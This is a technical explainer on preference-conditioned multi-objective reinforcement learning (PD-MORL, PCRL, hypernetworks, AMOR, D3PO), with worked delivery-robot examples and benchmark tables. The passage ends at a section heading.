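Multiplying the weighted sum by the cosine has little effect when the objectives have comparable units. The delivery robot's racing policy A returns (10, 0), and its balanced policy B returns (7, 6). At weights of (0.7, 0.3), A has the higher weighted sum, 7.0 to 6.7. B is closer to the weights in direction, with a cosine of 0.954 against 0.919, but A still has the higher product, 6.43 to 6.39. The table shows the speed weights at which each of the robot's four policies wins under each rule.

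| Rule | C (0, 10) | D (2, 8) | B (7, 6) | A (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | below 0.36 | never | 0.36 to 0.67 | above 0.67 |
| Weighted sum × cosine | below 0.34 | never | 0.34 to 0.70 | above 0.70 |
| Cosine alone | below 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.38 | 0.38 to 0.73 | above 0.73 |

The cosine alone picks D, which no weighted sum selects, on more than a quarter of the slider. But it doesn't measure how much the robot achieves. With weights of (0.7, 0.3), a policy that returned only (0.7, 0.3) would match perfectly, although B is far better on both objectives. Multiplying the cosine by the weighted sum usually prevents this, but not always. With weights of (0.9, 0.1), the product is higher for returns of (1, 2) than for (1, 5), so the agent would choose the lower return on the second objective with no gain on the first.

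Basaklar and colleagues also present a proof that their update is a contraction, like the envelope update, but the robot example shows that this isn't true in general. At a speed weight of about 0.698, A and B have the same product, so a tiny error in one estimate can switch the choice from A to B. Their utilities are 6.98 and 6.70, so the switch turns that tiny error into one of about 0.28 (before discounting), whereas a contraction would have shrunk it. The algorithm may still work in practice, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

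### Mapping the weights onto reachable returns

The returns of the best policy for some weights may not point in the direction of those weights. PD-MORL therefore adjusts the weights before it computes the cosine. With two objectives, it first trains an agent on each of three fixed weight settings: (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). It scales the three return vectors to length 1 and fits an interpolator, a function that passes through these points and estimates the values between them. The interpolator turns the user's weights into a projected direction, and PD-MORL updates the interpolator when training finds better solutions.

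For the delivery robot, the three settings produce A, B and C. If the interpolation is linear, it maps (0.7, 0.3) to (0.86, 0.39), which leans further towards safety. B then scores higher than A, 6.44 to 6.37.

The projection matters more when returns are negative, as with a time penalty. Suppose a submarine's weights are (0, 1), so that only time counts, and it can take a fast trip with a return of (1, −1) or a slow one with a return of (1, −8). Without the projection, the weighted sum and the cosine are both negative for each trip, so their product is positive, and the slow trip scores 7.9 while the fast one scores 0.7. If the projected direction points towards (1, −1), the fast trip scores higher.

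Everything then depends on the three initial solutions. For a one-legged hopper, Basaklar and colleagues report the following:

| Weights | Return on objective 1 | Return on objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1,778 | 4,971 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1,227 | 1,310 |
| (0, 1) | 3,533 | 3,165 |

The agent with all its weight on the first objective did worse on that objective than the agent with no weight on it, and the agent with equal weights did worst on both objectives. An interpolator fitted to these points would map the weights to the wrong directions. Basaklar and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest tuning the training settings.

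### Benchmark results

On Deep Sea Treasure, PD-MORL's hypervolume was 6% larger than envelope Q-learning's. On Fruit Tree, it was 10% larger with 64 fruits and 79% larger with 128. For the simulated robots, the main competitor was PG-MORL, an evolutionary method that stores a separate network for every solution. Each robot has two objectives, such as speed and energy efficiency, and the figures are averages of six runs.

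| Robot | PG-MORL hypervolume | PD-MORL hypervolume | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (millions) | 4.82 | 5.41 | +12% |
| HalfCheetah (millions) | 5.77 | 5.89 | +2% |
| Ant (millions) | 6.35 | 7.48 | +18% |
| Swimmer (tens of thousands) | 2.57 | 3.21 | +25% |
| Hopper (tens of millions) | 2.02 | 1.88 | −7% |

PD-MORL also needs far less storage than PG-MORL. On Walker, it used one network with 340,000 parameters, while PG-MORL kept 263 networks with 2.8 million parameters in total. Hypervolume measures only the set of returns, so the score would be the same if the weights were shuffled and each setting triggered another setting's behaviour. These results show that one network can produce many good trade-offs, but they don't show that the user gets the one they asked for.

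### Preference regions (PCRL)

In *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explicitly aim to give users control. They argue that existing agents often cover only a few of the solutions on the Pareto front and give users imprecise control over the trade-off. In their framework, PCRL, a preference corresponds to a region of the Pareto front, and the conditioned policy should produce behaviour within that region, even if leaving it would raise the weighted sum.

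They criticize the weighted sum partly for how it handles conflicting gradients. An objective's gradient is the direction of change in the network's parameters that improves the objective fastest. Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative. Suppose a network has two parameters, with a gradient of (3, 0) for speed and (−1, 1) for safety. With weights of (0.7, 0.3), the weighted sum moves the parameters in the direction (1.8, 0.3), which improves speed but harms safety. A small step in the direction (1, 2) would improve both.

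Researchers in multi-objective optimisation have developed algorithms that look for steps that improve every objective, but Yang, Zhou and colleagues say that mainstream multi-objective reinforcement learning has overlooked them. PCRL can use these algorithms in place of the weighted sum. Improving every objective isn't enough to give the user control, though, because it can lead to any point on the Pareto front. Yang, Zhou and colleagues therefore also designed a preference-regularised algorithm, which takes the user's preference into account during the optimisation.

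Their theoretical analysis covers convergence and controllability, whereas the envelope proof covers only utility. In environments with up to six objectives, they report significantly better controllability, more diverse solutions and higher utility than existing methods. The higher utility is a little surprising, since aiming at a region can mean giving up some utility, as when the delivery robot takes B over A. Better optimisation probably more than made up for that loss.

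### Exchange rates or target proportions

Under a weighted sum, weights are exchange rates. At (0.7, 0.3), one unit of speed is worth about 2.3 units of safety, so B's extra safety is worth less than the speed it loses. If the weights are target proportions instead, the goal is a speed-to-safety ratio of 7 to 3, and B's ratio of 7 to 6 is closer to that than A's ratio of 10 to 0.

A mine owner who knows the prices of two minerals means the weights as exchange rates. Someone who drags a slider to 70% speed probably has a mixture in mind, and would be surprised to learn that the other 30% produced no safety at all. Reading the weights as proportions loses little utility at this setting, since B's utility is only 4% below A's, but it can lose more at others. At (0.2, 0.8), choosing by cosine alone gives D, with a utility of 6.8, instead of C, with 8.0. If those utilities were profits, the mine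 owner would earn 15% less.

Another problem with target proportions is that, unlike exchange rates, they depend on where each objective's zero is. Suppose the designer gives the robot 10 extra points of safety for completing any delivery, whichever policy it follows. A becomes (10, 10) and B becomes (7, 16). The robot drives exactly as before, and A still leads by 0.3 under the weighted sum at (0.7, 0.3). But A is now also closer to the weights in direction, with a cosine of 0.93 against 0.73. An exact match can be wasteful too. The cosine would rank a policy that returned (7, 3) above the original B, even though B is just as fast and safer.

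A proportional rule can avoid this waste, for example by dividing each return by its weight and scoring the policy by the smallest result. At (0.7, 0.3), this gives B a score of 10 and A a score of 0, and improving an objective can never lower the score. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) studies a related rule, smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, which puts most emphasis on the objective furthest behind after weighting. For problems with finitely many states, the paper proves that under mild conditions each preference has exactly one best return vector, which changes gradually with the preference. A weighted sum guarantees neither property, as the delivery robot's jump from B to A shows.

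A practical weakness of exchange rates is that training code can change them without the user knowing. Many algorithms rescale rewards to keep learning stable. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) proves that for its method, which controls a hybrid truck's powertrain, rescaling the weighted sum preserves the user's weights. Rescaling each objective separately distorts them by an amount that depends on the current policy. For example, if speed varies four times as much as safety, dividing each by its own spread turns weights of (0.7, 0.3) into effective weights of about (0.37, 0.63). When every objective has a different spread, separate rescaling changes all weight settings except those that put all the weight on one objective.

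### A second network that generates the policy

PD-MORL gives its network the preference weights along with the observation. For Ant, the network receives 27 numbers describing the robot's state plus two weights, and the same parameters are used for every setting of the weights. According to *MOCHA* (2026), PD-MORL takes a long time to train, perhaps because one network has to represent both a complex range of trade-offs and robust control of the robot.

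The alternative is a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters of another network. The hypernetwork takes the user's preference weights and generates a policy whose only input is the observation. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) applied this idea to robots, and *MO-Playground* (2026) uses one hypernetwork for the actor and another for the critic.

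Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found that a hypernetwork is hard to train on its own. Its predictions fluctuate and are very sensitive to the length of the input vector, which changes whenever the user moves the slider: (1, 0) has length 1 and (0.5, 0.5) has length 0.71. They therefore blend the generated parameters φ(**w**) with an ordinary set θ₁ that is the same for all weights:

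$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_1 + \alpha\,\phi(\mathbf{w})$$

Here α sets how much of the policy is specific to the user's weights. Blending made a large difference to hypervolume:

| Robot | With blending | Generated parameters only |
|---|---|---|
| Walker (millions) | 5.36 | 1.47 |
| HalfCheetah (millions) | 5.92 | 4.65 |
| Ant (millions) | 8.63 | 1.39 |
| Swimmer (tens of thousands) | 3.22 | 2.11 |
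| Hopper (tens of millions) | 1.95 | 0.83 |

The hypernetwork method also uses PD-MORL's angle term, which makes a comparison between the two informative. The hypernetwork's hypervolume was 15% larger than PD-MORL's on Ant, less than 4% larger on three other robots and 1% smaller on Walker. These gains are modest for a more complicated design. Liu, Wu and colleagues also prove that their model has a higher capacity than PD-MORL's, where capacity measures how well a model can fit random noise. But higher capacity doesn't guarantee good training, as the model's collapse without blending shows.

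In their Fruit Tree results, they take a missing sparsity score (sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring solutions) to mean that PD-MORL and envelope Q-learning found only one policy. But Basaklar and colleagues left the score out because the solutions in this game are evenly spaced. The hypernetwork also has no sparsity score on the largest tree, where its hypervolume was the highest of the three methods.

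Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, compared three simpler ways to tell an agent which reward applies: fixed vectors, learned codes and a separate output layer for each reward. On 18 simulated control tasks, all three worked about equally well, and agents did clearly worse without this information. They measured performance on each robot's main task, not how well users could steer it, so a hypernetwork may still be better for steering.

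### Learning from data collected under other weights

Nauman and colleagues also asked how much control an agent can learn if it always collects data under one main reward. Their agent stores the components of that reward, such as progress and effort, and in about half of its updates it recalculates the reward with different settings. In one version, it multiplies each component's coefficient by a random factor between 0.25 and 4.

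The steering tests used three robots, with requests for different running speeds, standing heights or penalties on large actions. Average performance on the alternative settings was 0.58, compared with 0.26 for an agent trained only on the main reward. This was close to the performance of an agent that had also explored under the other settings and had three times as much experience. But control got weaker as requests moved further from the main task, because a robot that has only tried to run, for example, has little data about standing still.

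The same experiments complicate PCRL's argument against conflicting gradients. Alternative rewards tended to help more when their gradients conflicted more often with the main reward's (a correlation of 0.51 over 48 pairs). The conflicts also became much rarer during training. These were gradients in the critic, and the benefit was to the main task. Conflicts may therefore still weaken a user's control of the agent, but it isn't clear that removing them is an improvement.

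In offline learning, the agent can't act during training and has only recordings of other agents. Its value estimates are unreliable for actions that nobody tried, so the usual safeguard is to make it imitate the recordings to some extent. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, show how this goes wrong when the demonstrators had different preferences. They trained one policy for (1, 0) and another for (0, 1) on the full set of recordings for two robots. The two policies ended up with nearly the same returns, and both did worse than the demonstrators, because each had also imitated demonstrators with the opposite preference.

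To fix this, they discard recordings that conflict with the requested weights. They don't know the demonstrators' weights, so they estimate them by scaling each recording's returns to sum to one. A run of B, with returns of (7, 6), gets estimated weights of (0.54, 0.46). The algorithm then keeps only recordings whose estimated weights have a high enough cosine similarity to the requested weights.

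This mixes the two readings of a weight. The learner maximises a weighted sum, so at (0.7, 0.3) it should prefer A. But B's returns are closer to the direction of the weights, so a strict filter would keep the recordings of B and throw out those of A. A looser filter would keep A's recordings but let in more contradictory ones.

Lin and colleagues' method still works well on the benchmarks. Its strongest competitor, PEDA, uses the demonstrators' true weights. The version of the method that imitates with a diffusion model had a larger hypervolume than PEDA on four of five robots with recordings of mixed quality, and on two of five with expert recordings. On nine datasets from demonstrators who all had the same preference, PEDA also had to use estimated weights, and Lin and colleagues' method beat every competitor. The method isn't purely offline, because the best amount of imitation depends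 on the user's weights and the agent makes 30 trial runs to find it for each new setting.

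## Adjusting a robot's reward weights after training (AMOR)

PD-MORL's robots are all simulated, and each has just two objectives. In *AMOR*, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) at Disney Research trained a preference-conditioned policy with seven objectives and used its weights to tune a physical robot. Their robots are characters that imitate recorded human movement, such as walking and dancing. They presented the work at SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference.

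Engineers usually train such a character on a weighted sum of rewards for accuracy and smoothness, and every change to the weights can mean days of retraining. The problem is worse for a physical robot because the training simulator doesn't match the real machine exactly. Smoothness typically needs a much higher weight on hardware than in simulation, and engineers find out how much higher only by trying the policy on the robot. Weights that suit one motion may also be wrong for another.

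The objectives conflict because the character can't copy the recordings exactly. The recordings come from people, and fitting them to a body with different proportions leaves errors, such as feet that slide or sink into the floor. The weights determine where the policy gives up accuracy.

### Seven objectives on a common scale

AMOR multiplies each reward term by a fixed scale before applying the user's weights. It was trained separately for a simulated humanoid and a two-legged robot, with different scales for each.

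| Objective | What it rewards | Scale, humanoid | Scale, robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper body | Matching the recorded joint angles | 1 | 7 |
| Lower body | Matching the recorded joint angles | 1 | 7 |
| Ankles | Matching the recorded joint angles | 1 | 7 |
| Hands and feet | Matching their position, orientation and velocity | 1 | 1 |
| Root (the body's central segment) | Matching its orientation | 1 | 1 |
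| Velocity | Matching the root's speed and rotation | 1 | 2 |
| Smoothness | Low torques and accelerations, small changes between actions | 0.000001 to 0.00001 | 0.0000025 to 1.5 |

The scales are needed because the raw terms are squares of quantities in different units. A joint error of 0.1 radians contributes 0.01, while a torque of 30 newton-metres contributes 900. With equal weights on the raw numbers, the policy would do little except avoid torque. The humanoid's scale for torque, 0.00001, reduces the 900 to 0.009.

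The same weights don't mean the same thing on both characters because the scales differ. The robot's scale for changes between successive actions is 150,000 times the humanoid's.

Every objective also includes a constant bonus for each step on which the character hasn't fallen. Without it, the policy could learn to fall over immediately, because that would end the episode and stop the penalties. Since the weights sum to one, the bonus counts in full whatever weights the user chooses.

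### The MOPPO algorithm

AMOR's training algorithm, MOPPO, is a multi-objective version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO collects data by running the current policy, then makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely. It learns only from this fresh data. MOPPO uses each step with the weights the policy had when it collected that step, whereas Envelope Q-learning and PD-MORL can pair an old step with new weights.

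AMOR draws a weight vector uniformly from the simplex at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends, even when the reference motion switches to a different recording. It runs 8,192 simulated characters in parallel, so the training data always covers thousands of weight vectors.

The policy π(a | s, **c**, **w**) receives the character's state s, the weights **w** and a context **c**, which contains the current frame of the recording and a compressed summary of the frames around it. The critic receives the same inputs and predicts one return for each objective i, from the rewards that the character will collect for it from now on:

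$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^{2}\, r_{i,2} + \dots\right], \qquad i = 1, \dots, 7$$

Together, the seven predictions form a vector **V**.

MOPPO then computes the advantage of each action, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted. This is also a vector. In its simplest form, it compares the prediction before the step with the reward plus the prediction after it:

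$$\mathbf{A}_t = \mathbf{r}_t + \gamma\,\mathbf{V}(s_{t+1}, \mathbf{c}_{t+1}, \mathbf{w}) - \mathbf{V}(s_t, \mathbf{c}_t, \mathbf{w})$$

AMOR blends this with versions that look several steps ahead. The weights then combine the seven advantages into one number, which sets how strongly the update changes the probability of the action. If θ stands for the policy network's parameters, the direction of the update is

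$$\nabla_{\theta}\left(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}^{\pi}\right) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{A}_t)\,\nabla_{\theta} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \mathbf{c}_t, \mathbf{w})\right]$$

Suppose a sharp step has an advantage of +0.6 for the lower body, −0.4 for smoothness and 0 for the other five objectives. With equal weights of 1/7, the weighted advantage is about +0.03, so the network learns to make the step slightly more likely when given those weights. If smoothness has a weight of 0.5 and the other six objectives share the rest equally, the weighted advantage is −0.15, so the same network learns to make the step less likely when given these weights.

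MOPPO also rescales the weighted advantages by their average and spread over a batch of data. It does this after applying the weights, so the exchange rates between objectives don't change. Finally, it limits the size of each update as ordinary PPO does. If ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one and Â is the rescaled advantage, MOPPO maximises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

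If the value estimates were exact, weighting the rewards at the start would give the same update, but with learned estimates, it can matter when the weights are applied. Training each character took about five days on a single graphics card.

### Tests in simulation

Alegre and colleagues tested how varied the learned behaviour was by drawing 8,192 weight vectors and measuring the humanoid's returns under each one while it stood idle, walked and danced. None of the 8,192 results dominated another. This is weaker evidence of variety than it sounds, because a result dominates another only if it is at least as good on all seven objectives. Among 8,192 points scattered at random in a box, only about 10 would be non-dominated with two objectives, but about 1,460 would be with seven. Like hypervolume, the count also doesn't depend on which weights produced which returns.

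A more direct test used three values of the smoothness weight, with 32,768 episodes at each. The smoothness return improved as the weight increased. There is no comparable test for the other six weights, and no user study.

Later work suggests that each weight needs its own test. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, trained simulated humanoids with five style objectives, and one of their variants weights the advantages as MOPPO does. They raised one weight at a time and compared pairs of settings to see how often the higher weight gave the higher return. In one simulation framework, it did so in 98% of pairs for lifting the feet but only 53% for smoothness, where chance is 50%. In a second framework, with a different robot and different motion data, the average over all five objectives was 94%. AMOR's smoothness weight clearly worked, but that doesn't show that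 its other weights, such as the one on root orientation, work too.

Learning every weight setting at once also slows training. Ordinary PPO, trained only on equal weights, converged faster than MOPPO, which hadn't caught up when training ended. Alegre and colleagues expect longer training to narrow the gap.

The same comparison scored policies by the equally weighted total of their rewards. Puzzlingly, MOPPO's total was about the same whether its input was equal weights or random ones. Equal weights should do best on this measure, because they make that total the policy's objective. For the delivery robot, switching from equal to random weights would lower the average from 6.5 to about 5.5. The survival bonus may explain the result, since it is the same at every setting and could make up most of the total. It may also be that most changes to the weights alter the humanoid's behaviour only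 slightly.

### Tuning the physical robot

When the physical robot performed a dance with equal weights, its leg joints jittered much more than in simulation. Increasing the smoothness weight reduced the jitter and brought the real motion closer to the simulated one. The published measurements cover three of the robot's 20 joints, all in one leg, during one dance, so they illustrate the method but don't show how reliable it is.

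The harder test was a double pirouette, which an earlier fixed-weight controller called VMP could not perform. The engineers changed the weights directly on the robot, watched the effect of each one, and had a working pirouette after about a day. One training run takes five days, so trying ten settings by retraining could take weeks.

These were engineers who knew what a weight on root orientation meant. Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026) argue in *PROMO* that users shouldn't have to deal with such low-level terms. Their four-legged robot has three weights, for following commands, stability and energy efficiency, while the rewards for posture and foot timing stay fixed. They tested 100 weight settings in simulation, and the rank correlation between each weight and the return for its objective averaged 0.84 (1 means the two always rise together, and 0 means no relation). On a real Unitree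 Go2 robot, putting a weight of 0.8 on efficiency cut energy use by 11% to 30% compared with equal weights, depending on the commands. This is much better evidence of control than there is for AMOR, although it covers fewer objectives.

### Changing the weights during a motion

Constant weights weren't enough for the pirouette. The robot needed a high velocity weight at the start to build up its spin, and a higher smoothness weight at the end to come out of it cleanly. But AMOR's weights never change during a training episode. At time t, the policy has learned to maximise the first of these two sums, while a changing schedule calls for the second:

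$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^{k}\,\mathbf{w}_{t}\cdot\mathbf{r}_{t+k}\right] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^{k}\,\mathbf{w}_{t+k}\cdot\mathbf{r}_{t+k}\right]$$

The policy acts as if the current weights will last. While the velocity weight is high, it builds up speed without allowing for the smooth exit it will need later. After the change, the robot may also be in a state that was rare in training under the new weights, such as a fast spin with a high weight on smoothness. The engineers could correct for this by adjusting the schedule until the pirouette worked, but someone who moves a slider while the robot is working doesn't have that chance.

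Sudden changes in the weights don't seem to make robots fall, at least in short demonstrations. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025), a humanoid that trades off following commands against yielding to outside forces stayed upright when its weights changed every four seconds. In *PCHC* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues switched a simulated humanoid from one extreme setting to the other mid-task, and it didn't fall either. Neither demonstration shows whether the robot did as well as a policy trained for changing weights.

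Li and colleagues also measured control at constant weights. In one of their tasks, a Unitree G1 humanoid gets up from the floor, and the weights trade energy use against resistance to pushes. These are the results of 1,000 simulated trials at each setting:

| Weights (energy saving, resistance) | Average energy (joules) | Still standing after strong pushes |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 463 | 62% |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 481 | 68% |
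| (0.5, 0.5) | 518 | 76% |
| (0.25, 0.75) | 583 | 92% |
| (0, 1) | 666 | 97% |

Every step moves both numbers in the intended direction, though by uneven amounts. The reward for getting up is separate from the weights, so the robot tries to stand even at the extremes. The real G1 showed the same contrast between the extremes. But the method mainly suits tasks with two objectives, and a single slider is much easier to learn than AMOR's seven weights.

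### A second policy that sets the weights

Designing a weight schedule by hand for every motion would be slow, so Alegre and colleagues trained a second network, the high-level policy, to choose the weights. It takes the character and the reference motion as input and outputs a new weight vector 50 times a second. AMOR no longer changes, and uses those weights to produce joint commands.

The high-level policy's reward isn't a combination of the seven objectives. It comes from a discriminator, a third network that learns to distinguish recorded motion from simulated motion. If the discriminator gives a short stretch of motion a probability D of being a recording, the reward is

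$$r = -\log(1 - D)$$

A stretch rated at 10% earns about 0.11, and one rated at 90% earns 2.30. Training AMOR directly on this reward failed because the policy collapsed into a narrow range of behaviour. The high-level policy has an easier task because it can choose only among behaviours that AMOR has already learned. It also trains with changing weights, so it can learn how AMOR responds when they change.

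Over 80,000 simulated 30-second episodes, the high-level policy reduced the average joint error from 10.02 to 9.55 degrees, or about 5%. A new discriminator, trained only for the evaluation, also scored the motion as more realistic, with the average score rising from −18.02 to −15.48. These scores are log-odds, however, so even −15.48 means the discriminator assigned a probability of only about 2 in 10 million that the motion was recorded rather than simulated.

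The comparison was with equal weights, so a better set of constant weights might have improved the results just as much as changing the weights during a motion. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a four-legged robot that carries a stack of loose boxes on its back. Its two weights are for moving well and keeping the boxes in place. A second network updates them every 0.08 seconds, using only the robot's body sensors, and training penalises abrupt changes.

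On a real Go2, this system succeeded in 68 of 80 trials, against 54 for a policy trained on one fixed reward. In simulation, it succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best constant weights for each terrain and load, chosen in hindsight. The second network saved people from searching for good weights, but changing the weights continually wasn't better than choosing the right ones at the start.

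### What the chosen weights explain

The high-level policy's weights are readable, and Alegre and colleagues suggest using them to interpret the discriminator. The weights seem sensible. While the humanoid walks, the largest are on the feet, the lower body and smoothness. The velocity weight jumps at the start of a spin, and the tracking weights spike twice, coinciding with two high punches.

The weights that the high-level policy chooses are inputs to AMOR, and the discriminator's criteria are only one influence on them. If AMOR responds weakly to a weight, the high-level policy may have to set that weight very high to get a small effect. Where AMOR behaves the same over a range of weights, the exact values mean nothing. The chosen weights also depend on how much motion the discriminator receives at a time. With 2 frames, the high-level policy put more weight on velocity, and with 30 frames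 it put more on the lower body and feet. Alegre and colleagues say it is difficult to draw conclusions from this difference. A stronger test would be to change one of the chosen weights and see whether the discriminator's score falls.

An engineer who raises the smoothness weight wants smoother motion, but the high-level policy raises it to get a higher score from the discriminator, and nobody has specified how much smoothness matters. An animator could regain some control by editing the chosen weights afterwards. Otherwise, a person influences the weights by choosing the high-level reward, which can also obscure a trade-off. In the system that Namura and colleagues built, the second network's reward combines speed and box stability in proportions that the engineers fixed before training. A user who cares more about the boxes than the engineers did would have to retrain that network.

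*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) separates the weights that express the user's preferences from the weights that agents use to learn. The user sets weights for the whole team, for example on completing a task and saving energy. Each agent learns its own weights, which determine how it learns from its contribution to each objective. After each update, the algorithm scores the agents' new behaviour under the team's weights and adjusts their individual weights to improve that score. An agent can therefore put more weight on energy than the user does, if that improves the team's score under the user's weights.

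On four simulated tasks, agents that adjusted their weights at every step had a hypervolume 0.4% to 1.6% larger than that of agents trained with the team's weights alone. These gains are about the same size as the variation between training runs. The method also trains a separate set of policies for each setting of the team's weights, so a user who wants a new setting has to train again.

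## Why a policy may ignore its weights, and one remedy (D3PO)

Most changes to AMOR's weights may have barely altered its humanoid's behaviour. D3PO, an algorithm from 2026, is meant to prevent this. Its developers blame two problems in training. When an action helps one objective but hurts another, adding up their advantages too early cancels much of the learning signal. The policy can also settle on a single behaviour for all weights. Like MOPPO, D3PO trains one preference-conditioned policy with PPO, but it applies the weights later in the update and adds a penalty for behaving alike under different weights.

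### When objectives disagree

Suppose the delivery robot cuts a corner, with an advantage of +4 for speed and −3 for safety. With equal weights, the weighted advantage is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = +0.5. The two terms have a combined magnitude of 3.5, so 86% of it has cancelled. D3PO's developers tracked this percentage during training with early weighting, and on several tasks it reached 50% to 65%. They also found that on their hardest tasks, the gradients of pairs of objectives pointed in opposing directions in roughly 30% to 55% of training steps. The objectives often agreed early in training, when a robot was still learning to stay upright, and conflicted more as the policy approached the Pareto front.

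These numbers are less worrying than they seem. A user with equal weights slightly prefers that the robot cut the corner, and +0.5 correctly reflects that preference. Conflict is also unavoidable on the Pareto front, where no small change can improve every objective. At the best policy for a given set of weights, the weighted gradients normally cancel completely, so a high rate of conflict may mean that training is nearly finished. Whether cancellation does harm depends on how PPO uses the sum.

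### Clipping before or after weighting

PPO uses each batch of data for several updates, and the data becomes less reliable as the policy changes, so PPO clips ρ, the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. With a clip range of 0.2, raising the probability of a good action no longer improves the objective once ρ passes 1.2, and lowering that of a bad action no longer improves it once ρ falls below 0.8. Clipping doesn't block changes in the opposite direction, so PPO still corrects a bad action that has become more likely.

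MOPPO adds up the weighted advantages and then clips the total. D3PO clips each objective separately and then applies the weights:

$$L_{\text{early}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho)\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{A}\right)\right], \qquad L_{\text{late}} = \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho)\,A_i\right)\right]$$

Suppose earlier updates have already raised the probability of cutting the corner by 30%, so ρ = 1.3.

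| | Advantage | 1.3 × advantage | 1.2 × advantage | PPO uses the smaller | Gradient for ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early: weighted total | +0.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 (clipped) | 0 |
| Late: speed | +4 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 (clipped) | 0 |
| Late: safety | −3 | −3.9 | −3.6 | −3.9 (not clipped) | −3 |

Early weighting gives no gradient here, but late weighting gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5, which makes the robot less likely to cut the corner.

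By the user's own weights, cutting the corner is still slightly better than expected, yet late weighting lowers its probability. The developers say that early weighting throws away a valid signal here, but it is more accurate to call late weighting a stronger brake, because when the objectives disagree about an action, it always pulls the action's probability back towards the permitted range. At a ratio of 0.7, for example, it raises the probability with a gradient of +2, compared with +0.5 under early weighting.

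Within that range, the two orders give the same gradient, +0.5 in this example. Every batch starts at a ratio of 1, so both orders make the same first update, with the same cancellation. Late weighting changes the update only for disputed actions whose probability has already moved by more than 20%, so it doesn't recover most of the magnitude that cancels.

### Normalising each objective

The two orders can differ even at a ratio of 1 if the algorithm normalises each objective's advantages separately. If speed advantages typically vary by 4 and safety advantages by 1, dividing each by its own spread turns (+4, −3) into (+1, −3). The equally weighted total is then −1, so the robot learns not to cut the corner, although the user hasn't moved the slider.

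Rownak and colleagues prove that this distortion changes each requested weight by at most a factor equal to the largest spread divided by the smallest, which is 4 here. Separate normalisation still helps in one way, because it stops the objective with the largest swings from dominating the update. But the weights then apply to each objective's typical swings rather than its units.

The order of operations also matters, because multiplying each advantage by its weight and then normalising each objective would cancel the weights. Dividing by the spread removes any constant factor. D3PO's formula uses raw advantages, but its published settings turn on normalisation of both advantages and rewards. If the code normalises each objective separately, D3PO's weights have shifted as well.

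### One behaviour for all weights

Ignoring the weights can be a fairly good strategy. If a network's output doesn't depend on them, the updates for all the randomly drawn weights add up to ordinary training on the average weights. De las Heras Molins and colleagues remove the weights from MOPPO's input to train such a policy as an uncontrollable baseline. For the delivery robot, the average weights are (0.5, 0.5), so the robot would always follow the balanced policy B. Its average utility would be 6.5, or 84% of the best possible 7.73. To get the rest, the network has to learn several ways of driving and when to use each.

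D3PO penalises this kind of collapse with a diversity term:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s,\mathbf{w})\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot\mid s,\mathbf{w}')\right) - \alpha\lVert\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}'\rVert_1\right)^2\right]$$

Here **w**′ is a slightly altered copy of **w**, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The distance between **w** and **w**′ is the sum of the absolute differences between their corresponding entries. With α = 1, the value D3PO uses, moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) sets a target divergence of 0.2.

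Suppose the policy draws a motor torque from a bell curve with a fixed standard deviation σ. If a change in the weights shifts the centre of the curve by d, the divergence is d²/(2σ²), so the policy meets the target when d is about 0.63σ. The policy can learn which way to shift only from the rewards, because d is squared and a shift in either direction counts equally towards the diversity term. A robot that sped up when the user asked for more safety would satisfy that term as well as one that slowed down.

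The term can also push the policy towards unnecessary differences in behaviour. The delivery robot should drive the same way at every speed weight from 0.40 to 0.65, but the term penalises it for doing so. The developers expect the rewards to outweigh the term in such cases, which is plausible because they multiply the term by only 0.01. The target also shrinks in proportion to the distance between the weights, while the divergence of a smooth policy shrinks with the square of that distance. For very close weights, the target is therefore larger than the divergence a smooth policy can produce.

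### Which change helps

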